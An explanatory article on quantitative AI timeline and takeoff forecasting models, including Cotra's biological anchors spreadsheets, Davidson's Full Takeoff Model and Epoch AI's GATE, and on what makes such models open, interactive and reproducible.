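# Open, interactive and reproducible models of AI futures

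## What makes a forecasting model open, interactive or reproducible?

A quantitative model of AI futures calculates a forecast from stated assumptions about AI. It uses rules to connect inputs, such as the yearly growth of computing power, and produces an output, such as a single date or a path over many years. Researchers use these models mostly to forecast timelines and takeoff speed. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all of a company's programming. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one, and its speed is measured by the length of that period. Some models also cover the economy. *GATE* (2025), a paper on a simulator from the research group Epoch AI, traces output growth, consumption, investment and automation together.

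One reason to write a forecasting model down is that experts disagree widely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the work of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The group bases its own view on many arguments, and its members say that a model lets them weigh these explicitly instead of in their heads. A reader who disagrees can then look for the specific number or rule they dispute, provided that the modeller has published enough to find it.

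### A toy model

Most of these models measure AI progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Efficiency is included because a better algorithm reaches the same ability with less training, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a developer doubles its hardware and triples the efficiency of its algorithms, it has six times the effective compute.

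Suppose that a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that effective compute grows fourfold a year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of 4 to the power *t*, so the milestone arrives when that factor equals 1,000:

*t* = ln(1000) / ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years.

The 1,000 and the 4 are *parameters*, numerical inputs that a reader may change. Their values when somebody opens the model are its *default settings*. A modeller may also save a full set of values, such as one author's best guess, as a named *preset* that readers can load at once. A *playground* is a web page where readers change parameters and see the results, usually with a slider or a box for each parameter. Moving the growth slider from 4 to 3 delays the milestone to 6.3 years. Putting it back and raising the requirement to 10,000 gives 6.6 years. It may well surprise a newcomer that a requirement ten times as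 large adds less than two years, which happens because growth multiplies.

| Effective compute needed | Threefold growth a year | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 times today's | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 10,000 times today's | 8.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |

Nobody knows which row or column is right, so modellers often replace a single value with a *probability distribution*, which states how likely each possible value is. A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs the model many times, drawing the parameters at random from their distributions each time, to produce a distribution of dates. If the nine cells of the table are equally likely, the median date is 4.2 years away. A *median-parameter run*, which sets both parameters to their medians (fourfold growth and a requirement of 1,000), gives 5.0 years. The two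 results differ because tenfold growth is much further from fourfold than threefold is. Such differences can arise even in a model this small, and a date quoted without saying which method produced it can mislead readers by months or years.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a small web app with three parameters. The first is present coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, for which Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2. The second is the time it takes for the excess over 1 to double, which he expected to be five months. The third is the uplift at which AI could take over all coding, which he set at 20. With these values, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift was around 1.04. Changing only that parameter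 to 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, because the excess then starts at 0.04 and has to double nearly nine times.

### Where the numbers come from

The toy model's fourfold growth is only an illustration. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent rise in effective compute for AI training at about tenfold a year. Measurements can narrow an estimate like that, but for other parameters there is little to measure, and the distribution records somebody's judgment. One parameter in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* concerns how quickly trained judges can tell human from machine-written text. With the help of an internal poll, Epoch's staff gave it a median of 53.1, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290, and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter they had. The 85th percentile is almost thirty times the 15th, so the decimals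 suggest more precision than the estimate has.

The effective compute that a milestone requires is even harder to estimate. Older models base the estimate on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project started instead from the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The modellers extrapolate the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and guess which horizon would correspond to their milestone, so this one parameter combines data and judgment.

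Forecasters also know that their models leave things out, so they may adjust the output to reach a final view, called an *all-things-considered forecast*. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the group's model of December 2025 gave a median of late 2030. His all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. A playground would show this adjustment only if someone added it.

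### What a slider cannot change

Neither slider in the toy model can change its rule that effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year. A critic might expect fourfold growth for two years and then, as chips run short, only twofold, which would put the milestone about 8.0 years away. The critic can get the same date by lowering the growth slider to roughly 2.4, but the modeled growth would then be too slow at first and too fast afterwards. The sliders also can't represent the view that AI will speed up its own development, which would require growth to rise as effective compute rises.

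The modeller partly chooses where a model's rules end and its parameters begin. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. He also changed the rule for how labour and computing power combine in research, using the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard in economics that raises each to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The AI Futures Model uses a more general formula, which has a parameter with a median of -0.15. Setting that parameter to zero gives Cobb-Douglas, so Kwa's change of rule is equivalent to changing the value of an existing parameter.

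Kwa also removed time horizon from the model. He doubted that anyone could estimate well the parameter that governs whether time horizon's growth accelerates, and that parameter alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Sliders can't remove an input, so Kwa had to write a new model, which he published as a *notebook*, a document that mixes text, runnable code and the code's output. Six months later Lifland and colleagues added a drop-down menu to their website that lets visitors base the forecast on time horizon, coding uplift or revenue. Visitors can now change this rule themselves, but they can still choose only from the options the modellers have built.

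### Three properties that come apart

A model is *open* if outsiders can inspect its inputs, rules and code. It is *interactive* if a reader can change parameters and see the effect without programming. It is *reproducible* if somebody else who runs the same code on the same data gets the same results. A good website does not guarantee all three properties, though people tend to speak as if it did.

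A model can be interactive without being open, as when a website runs it on a server and the owner keeps the code private. A developer can also release some parts of a model and not others. Epoch AI announced its *GATE* simulator (2025) with a technical paper, documentation and an interactive tool, but did not mention a code repository. There may be one elsewhere. Without the code, outsiders could study the equations but could not check how Epoch's programmers had implemented them.

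Published code can stop running when the software it depends on changes, which leaves a model open but not reproducible. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* cites a study in which less than half of the code was executable, even after the researchers had contacted the original authors. Conversely, a company may be able to rebuild its old forecasts exactly from code that no outsider has seen. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) records the term "private reproducibility" for a researcher's ability to do this with past work.

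Scientists have used the word "reproducible" in opposite senses. The clearest reference point is the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that the US Congress mandated. It defines *reproducibility*, also called *computational reproducibility*, as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. *Replicability*, by contrast, means that separate studies of one question reach consistent results, each using its own data.

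Barba traces the first of these terms to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose Stanford group wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. In 2009 a machine learning workshop paper swapped the meanings of the two words, and others followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, also used the swapped meanings when it began awarding badges to papers with checked results. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it later exchanged its definitions to match the rest of science. On ACM badges from before May 2020, each word therefore has the meaning that the other has on later badges.

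*Replication* of a forecasting model needs some interpretation, because nobody can collect a second sample of the 2030s. A researcher can bring new data to the same question, or write the code again independently, as the ACM now requires for "replicated" results. Kwa's eight-parameter model partly replicates a larger one. He forecast that 99% of AI research and development would be automated by 2032, and concluded that the larger model's findings were fairly robust to simplification. But he started from the larger model and borrowed many of its assumptions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would have been.

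A reproducible result can still be wrong because, as the National Academies point out, an undetected error in the code produces the same wrong result each time. If the toy model's programmer had typed log base 10 in the numerator and the natural logarithm in the denominator, everyone who ran the file would get 2.2 years.

### From prose to web page

A modeller can disclose a forecast in several forms, and each gives a critic something different to work with.

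| What the modeller publishes | The toy model in that form | What a critic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "At current growth the milestone is about five years off" | The reasons given, though hardly the arithmetic |
| Equations | *t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*), with the values of *R* and *g* | Whether the rule matches the argument and the answer follows from it |
| Spreadsheet | Two input cells and a formula cell | Each intermediate value, and the effect of replacing any number |
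| Code | A script that draws *R* and *g* at random and computes *t* each time | Steps that the text leaves out |
| Code, data and software environment | The script, the measurements behind *g*, and the versions of all software used | Whether the published figure comes out of the published materials |
| Web interface | Two sliders and a graph | How far the answer moves under the critic's own values |

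Even with a formula this short, choices made in turning the equations into code can change the forecast. Suppose that in one draw out of five, effective compute does not grow, so the milestone never arrives. A programmer who discards those draws gets an earlier median than one who keeps them as "never", even though both use the same equation. Papers often omit such details. *Open and reproducible research in musculoskeletal imaging* attributes the frequent absence of starting values and parameters to length limits. The statistician Roger Peng, quoted in *Learning from reproducing computational results*, argued in 2011 that code gives a level of detail that descriptions in ordinary language lack.

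Reproducing a model's results takes more than its code. *Sustainable computational science*, which describes a journal for independent re-implementations of published research, warns that authors who supply a compressed archive of source code may wrongly believe that their work is reproducible. The National Academies recommend that researchers also share the input data, the parameters for each computational step, and a record of the operating system, hardware and software libraries. Two runs of the same Monte Carlo simulation will still differ slightly unless the programmer fixes the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws.

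The web interface comes last in the table because it requires the least effort from the reader, but it does not include everything listed above it. A page of sliders that shows none of the underlying model discloses less than a page of equations. The fullest disclosure combines several forms, as on the website for the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates how quickly AI could automate the economy. The site, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists a playground, a summary of 10,000 Monte Carlo samples, a mathematical description and a code repository.

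### The main models, 2020 to 2026

The older medians in this list come from the comparison in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

- **2020:** Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain. Its median is 2050.
- **2023:** Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model adds the effect of AI that automates AI research. His original settings gave 2040.
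- **March 2025:** Epoch AI's GATE links automation to investment and economic growth. Its median parameters give 2034.
- **April 2025:** The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, forecasts a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding work of a leading company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. Median-parameter runs gave 2027 to 2028.
- **December 2025:** The same group's AI Futures Model covers both timelines and takeoff. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that fully automates coding, and the comparable date moved to 2032.
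- **February 2026:** Kwa publishes his eight-parameter alternative at METR.
- **April 2026:** In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.
- **August 2026:** Lifland and colleagues add coding uplift and revenue as bases for the forecast. Their medians now run from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland).
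- **November 2026:** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. From a METR report they infer that AI has already sped up AI progress 1.7-fold, a pace to which even their most aggressive model run of August had given a chance of less than 4%.

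## What could readers do with the biological anchors spreadsheets and notebook?

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published her *Draft report on AI timelines*. It forecast the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For several years many arguments about AI timelines started from her model. She also released files in which people who disagreed with the model could enter their own numbers.

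### What the files contained

Cotra shared the report in a Google Drive folder. The report is over 200 pages long with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. It came with spreadsheets and a notebook.

| File | What it holds | What a reader could change |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The reasoning and sources behind the estimates | Nothing, though Cotra asked for comments |
| Python notebook | The probability distribution for the computation that training would require | In a copy, the weights, the distributions and the code itself |
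| Spreadsheets | Forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, in best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions | In a copy, any cell |

Ought, a research organisation, also connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could see other people's forecasts for some of the parameters.

The three versions of the inputs worked as presets. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with the best guess and 45% with the aggressive ones. The corresponding medians were roughly 2090, 2052 and 2040. Cotra warned that many inputs weren't "pinned down well", and asked readers not to post the key graphs on social media. She expected many readers to know more than she did about prices, algorithms and spending, and encouraged them to make their own forecasts in a template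 spreadsheet.

### The calculation, step by step

The first quantity is the computation that somebody would have needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra compared it with six biological quantities, her *anchors*:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs during childhood.
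- The evolution anchor is the computation that evolution performed between the first organisms with neurons and humans.
- Three neural network anchors start from the computing speed of the brain, with an adjustment for how much less efficient an artificial network might be. This gives the size of the network, and the size determines how much training data it needs. The three anchors (short, medium and long) differ in how much work the network must do before it can learn from one data point. Predicting the next word takes very little, while learning to carry out a long plan might take a great deal.
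- The genome anchor takes the size of the network from the size of the human genome and assumes that each data point takes a lot of work.

Cotra gave the medium neural network anchor a weight of 30%, the short one 20% and the long one 15%. The evolution and genome anchors got 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The notebook averages the six distributions with these weights and trims the low end, because the lifetime anchor put some probability on amounts of computation that developers had already used. The resulting distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

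The spreadsheets then forecast how much computation a developer could afford:

affordable computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about fifty years and then level off. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, double in cost about every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly as it approached 1% of GDP. The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below the affordable amount. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the best-guess inputs gave about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

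Hadshar summarises the growth in spending as one doubling every 2.5 years from 2025, so by 2050, for example, spending doubles ten times. The price of computation halves ten times over the same period. If algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years, which is within Cotra's range, they halve it ten times between 2020 and 2050. Each factor is therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and their product is about a billion. So a developer in 2050 could afford about a billion times the effective compute of a $1 billion run in 2025 that used the algorithms of 2020. This is an increase of nine orders of magnitude, while the distribution spans 26.

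The output is the date when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. It is easy to misread as the date when transformative AI arrives, which would be later because building and deploying the system would take more time.

### Changing one number

The same arithmetic shows roughly what a single change does. By the median year of 2052, spending and prices have each contributed 10.8 doublings of effective compute and algorithms 10.7, which makes 32.3 in all. Suppose that spending doubles every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5. The total then reaches 32.3 after *n* years from 2025, where

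*n*/8.4 + *n*/2.5 + (*n* + 5)/3 = 32.3,

so *n* is about 36 and the median moves from 2052 to 2061.

Calculating by hand is less reliable for algorithmic progress. If the halving time for algorithms drops from three years to 1.5 and Cotra's other values stay the same, the hand calculation gives a median of about 2045. But Hadshar, who worked with a copy of the spreadsheet, found that adjusting her value for this input did not significantly shift the results. Her main run assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's, but much slower growth in spending and slower falls in price. It gave a median of about 2090, whereas the hand calculation with her numbers gives the early 2060s.

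The gap is three decades probably because the spreadsheet limits the total gain from algorithms, so a faster rate would only reach the limit sooner. The change in spending would then matter more, moving the median to about 2067 instead of 2061. Someone who had read only a summary of the model, including the one above, would have no reason to suspect this.

### What other people got out of it

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made the most thorough revision. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he published his modified notebook and spreadsheets with his reasons for the changes. He tried to change as few parameters as possible.

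| Input | Cotra's best guess | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time, algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Halving time, price of computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Computing speed needed, relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short neural network | 20% | 24% | 40% |
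| Medium neural network | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long neural network | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

The third row probably matters more than its position in the table suggests. Hobbhahn's best guess is that running the network takes about a thirtieth of the computation that Cotra estimated. A smaller network also needs less training data, so the computation for training falls by more than a factor of thirty.

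He also made a third version, with a median of about 2041, to represent his personal view. He wanted it to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown problems. The spreadsheet had no cells for these, so he adjusted the anchor weights until the distribution looked right to him, and told readers to mostly ignore those weights. Anyone who copied this version without reading his post would mistake the weights for estimates about brains and genomes. By December 2023 he had moved to a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence, and thought even his aggressive version was too slow.

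Hadshar's run, which she wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, used inputs from the institute's 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record at forecasting. Their median answers implied that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million and that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. The slow doubling contributed most to the late median of 2090. The median was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with their most conservative ones.

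There are good reasons not to put much weight on 2090. By 2023, a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters had also not answered any question about the requirement distribution, so Hadshar kept Cotra's, and she cautioned that the model is very sensitive to it. The superforecasters didn't believe the result either. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. Some of the difference comes from the institute's definition of the term, which required economic growth of more than 15% in a year. Still, a reader can supply several inputs to a model and reject the rest of it, and the resulting date is then not really the reader's forecast.

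These runs used the same framework, but their results were more than fifty years apart. Some inputs matter more than others. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that dropping every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Hobbhahn got a much earlier date by moving the centre of the distribution as well as its edges.

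### Criticisms that came from opening the files

Matthew Barnett points out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) that Cotra used a full probability distribution for the training requirement but single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending, which a reader of the graphs alone could easily miss. The final curve therefore omits any uncertainty about those three and understates the overall uncertainty. Readers can change the numbers in the spreadsheet, but they can't enter a range unless somebody rebuilds it. Hobbhahn ran into the same limitation.

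Barnett also thought that hardware prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed. They had recently halved about every 3.5 years, and he expected them to keep falling at that pace or more slowly. He concluded that the date should be later and less certain. A commenter replied that a wider distribution also gives more probability to very early dates, such as those before 2030. The commenter was right about the arithmetic, and given what has happened since, the early dates look like the more important omission.

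David Roodman reviewed the report in April 2020, before its public release, and objected to what he called its ecumenical approach. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* contrasts this with Bayesian reasoning, which combines two normal distributions for the same quantity into one whose mean is closer to that of the more precise distribution. Suppose one anchor points to 10³⁰ FLOP and another to 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions with equal weights, as Cotra's method does, gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent measurements of the same quantity gives about 2.1. Cotra's choice seems better, since the anchors are rival theories and at most one of them is likely to be right, but a reader who wanted to try the alternative would have to rewrite part of the notebook, because changing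 the weights would not be enough.

Other critics examined one anchor at a time. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* points to an assumption behind all six anchors, that nearly all the computation in training goes to running the network and very little to simulating its surroundings. This is plausible for training on text but much less so for animals evolving in a physical world. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, used thermodynamics to re-estimate the evolution anchor.

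The report's length also led people to write guides to it. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gave its best-guess results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Holden Karnofsky summarized the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* and called the model the most informative forecast he knew of. He wrote that even some of the most extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century, and that this claim needed fewer assumptions than the rest. Barnett traced the claim to the assumption about hardware prices. With Cotra's own conservative inputs, nobody comes close to affording the computation of evolution by 2100.

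### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she recalled that the modelling had given her about a 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and that her all-things-considered forecast had been close to this. Her new forecast was 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Some of her changes were corrections to inputs. Hadshar records that Cotra had taken her prices from a chip whose successor was two to three times as powerful, and that large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental prices she had used. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections make computation between 6 and 13.5 times cheaper, which moves the median two to three years earlier in the hand calculation.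 Cotra also became more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which moves the median later.

So most of the ten years must have come from elsewhere. Cotra's other reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that short-horizon training could be enough, and surprise at how fast AI was progressing. A reader could represent the added confidence in short-horizon training by putting more weight on the short neural network anchor. The lower bar changes which event the model forecasts, and no cell sets that. The surprise is a judgment from outside the model. When Epoch AI compared published timelines, it listed the 2052 median among model results and Cotra's 2040 among judgments, which seems right.

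### What the format made hard

Anyone who opens a spreadsheet can inspect every value and formula, but the cells don't follow the order of the author's reasoning, and numbers often have no explanation beside them. Cotra used a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. Hadshar could see those rates but declined to work out equivalents for the superforecasters, because she did not find Cotra's method for choosing the rates very transparent. Hobbhahn warned that he might have misunderstood the report or modified the code incorrectly, which was sensible because the inputs were in one file, the distribution in another and the reasons in 200 pages of text.

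Saved copies also do not receive later corrections to the original. Hadshar's comparison uses Cotra's hardware price from 2022 alongside a 46% probability by 2050 from the 2020 version. Hobbhahn compared his work with the 2020 inputs only, and said so. "Cotra's median" may refer to 2040, 2050 or 2052, but only 2052 is an output of the files. A reader who wanted to check how the anchors were combined could not open one linked model, built in the web tool Guesstimate.

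### What later models replaced

The forecast is now out of date, and Alexander attributes most of its error to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model built on her framework, had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was about 200% in Epoch AI's later data. Effective compute as a whole grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had expected.

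Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal they can't yet measure. The study's rate was already too slow for frontier AI, so her adjustment made her estimate less accurate.

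Alexander thinks that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to those of 2026. That holds if algorithms can keep improving without limit. If the spreadsheet caps their total gain, as Hadshar's results suggest, a reader who entered the right rate in 2020 would hardly have moved the median, and would have needed to find and raise the cap as well.

Davidson took most of his training requirements from Cotra. John Crox later put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030, as Alexander reports. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model kept Cotra's division into requirements and affordability but replaced the biological comparisons with *scaling laws*, which relate a system's performance to the computation used to train it. The model's default settings gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Readers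 could change its inputs on a web page instead of having to copy a notebook and a spreadsheet.

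## How do interactive takeoff and growth simulators work?

In Cotra's spreadsheets, AI has no effect on how fast chips and algorithms improve or budgets grow. But AI that could do much of a researcher's job would presumably speed up research well before it could do every job. Two later simulators include this feedback. Tom Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy in 2023, and Epoch AI wrote the code and built a playground at takeoffspeeds.com. In March 2025 Epoch AI released its own simulator, GATE, which Ege Erdil had started.

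In both models, investment buys effective compute, more effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Davidson specified how fast he expects people to increase investment, whereas Erdil and his colleagues used an optimiser to search for the level of investment that would be best for an imaginary household. This difference changes both the results and what it is like to use the playground.

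### What the Full Takeoff Model measures

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that somebody could do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Each task's weight is proportional to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it.

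Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's work, uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate the task only if there were enough chips to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The model doesn't require people to actually let AI write their emails, so a three-year takeoff in the model is compatible with much slower change in offices and factories.

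The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson rejected 5% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for it, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the economy at that point. Employers worldwide pay roughly $50 trillion a year for human work, so AI that could do 20% of it would add about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson found that two inputs affect the length of takeoff more than any others:

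- The *training requirement* is the same quantity as in Cotra's report, but for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP.
- The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI for 20% of the tasks. His best guess is 10,000, so the 20% milestone needs 10³² FLOP.

There is little evidence about the size of the gap, and Davidson considered anything from a factor of about 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to close the gap, which would make it a factor of 90,000. He also made an estimate from human brains. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times larger might gain 120 points, which would imply a gap of around 100. Davidson calls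 this extrapolation heroic. It also assumes that ability lies on a single scale, but AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so I expect the true gap to be larger than the brain comparison implies.

### One step of the simulation

The model moves forward in small time steps. Each step starts from the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, as in Cotra's spreadsheets. Here, though, spending on the run is world spending on AI chips multiplied by the share of those chips used in the run. The step then goes as follows.

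1. The program converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess run, 10³² FLOP gives 20% and 10³⁶ gives 100%, with interpolation in between. It also checks whether there are enough chips to run the AI.
2. It puts this share into three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term.
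3. It uses the research results to improve chips and algorithms. If *R* is all the research spending so far, FLOP per dollar grows in proportion to *R*⁵ and software in proportion to *R*^1.25. Doubling *R* makes chips 32 times as efficient but algorithms only 2.4 times.
4. It updates capital, chips and budgets, and the next step begins.

The production functions have *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), which means that a single number, *ρ*, sets how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson explains the effect with a simplified economy that has no capital. Suppose AI automates a share *x* of the tasks and people move to the rest. If AI only matches human output on each task, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). With unlimited AI, the factor is

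1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*),

which is the cube of the first factor at his best guess of *ρ* = −0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | AI matches human output per task | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Even unlimited AI gives a limited gain, because the tasks that people still do limit the total. The same arithmetic applies to research, where AI's contribution multiplies that of rising budgets. If budgets double the research input and AI doubles it again, it becomes four times as large.

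The full model also reserves some tasks for machines and equipment, so output stays limited even after AI has automated every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI without extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold, though the long report gives fourfold, and hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research is limited by the computing power available for experiments.

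Investment in Davidson's model follows fixed rules. He assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Before then, labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and labour in software research by about 20%. Afterwards the rates rise to 17% and 25%, and developers rapidly increase the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run until it reaches a cap. He based the 17% partly on US defence and space research after the Second World War. He calls his investment assumptions "hacky" and lists the lack of any model of firms' incentives as a limitation.

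### How five years became three

Davidson reports several lengths for takeoff, and they show how much each part of the model contributes.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| By hand, without AI's help in research | 8 years |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI's help, best-guess parameters | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs | 2.9 years |

The hand calculation uses only the gap and a growth rate. A 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude. Developers can cover about one of them by using more of the world's chips for a single run, and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The full model includes more bottlenecks, which lengthen the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI automate research then cuts the time by more than half.

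The fall from five years to three comes from how Davidson's program sampled the parameters. Some combinations of parameters imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Davidson considered that false in 2023, so the program redrew the other parameters until the combination no longer implied it. This removed many large gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The program also sampled cases in which AI research is easier to automate than other work, and these have faster takeoffs.

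The median takeoff was three years, but a tenth of the runs that reached full automation by 2100 had a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, and another tenth had one longer than 12.5 years. Davidson's all-things-considered forecast also has a median of three years, but its 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 20 years. Its range is wider because he allowed for sudden jumps in AI ability and for delays in collecting data and deploying AI.

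The model's date for full automation also varies by source. Davidson's report gives a Monte Carlo median of 2043 and a best-guess date of 2044. The description on the model's website gives a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, without explaining the difference, and the AI Futures Project's later comparison used 2040. Anyone quoting the model should specify the version, especially since its inputs were later corrected.

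### Changing the training requirement

Many people thought that 10³⁶ FLOP was too high, so Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo simulation with a median requirement of about 10³¹.

| Result | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
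| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

Dividing the requirement by 100,000 brings the median forward by about ten years. The early end of the distribution moves much less, presumably because those runs already had low requirements. Takeoff gets shorter because the gap can't be larger than the distance between today's AI and full automation. Developers also reach the 20% milestone while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cover much of the gap just by buying more.

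Davidson's sampling links the requirement to the gap and to the growth of investment, so a lower requirement tends to come with a smaller gap and faster investment growth. A playground user who lowers only the requirement may therefore get a different result.

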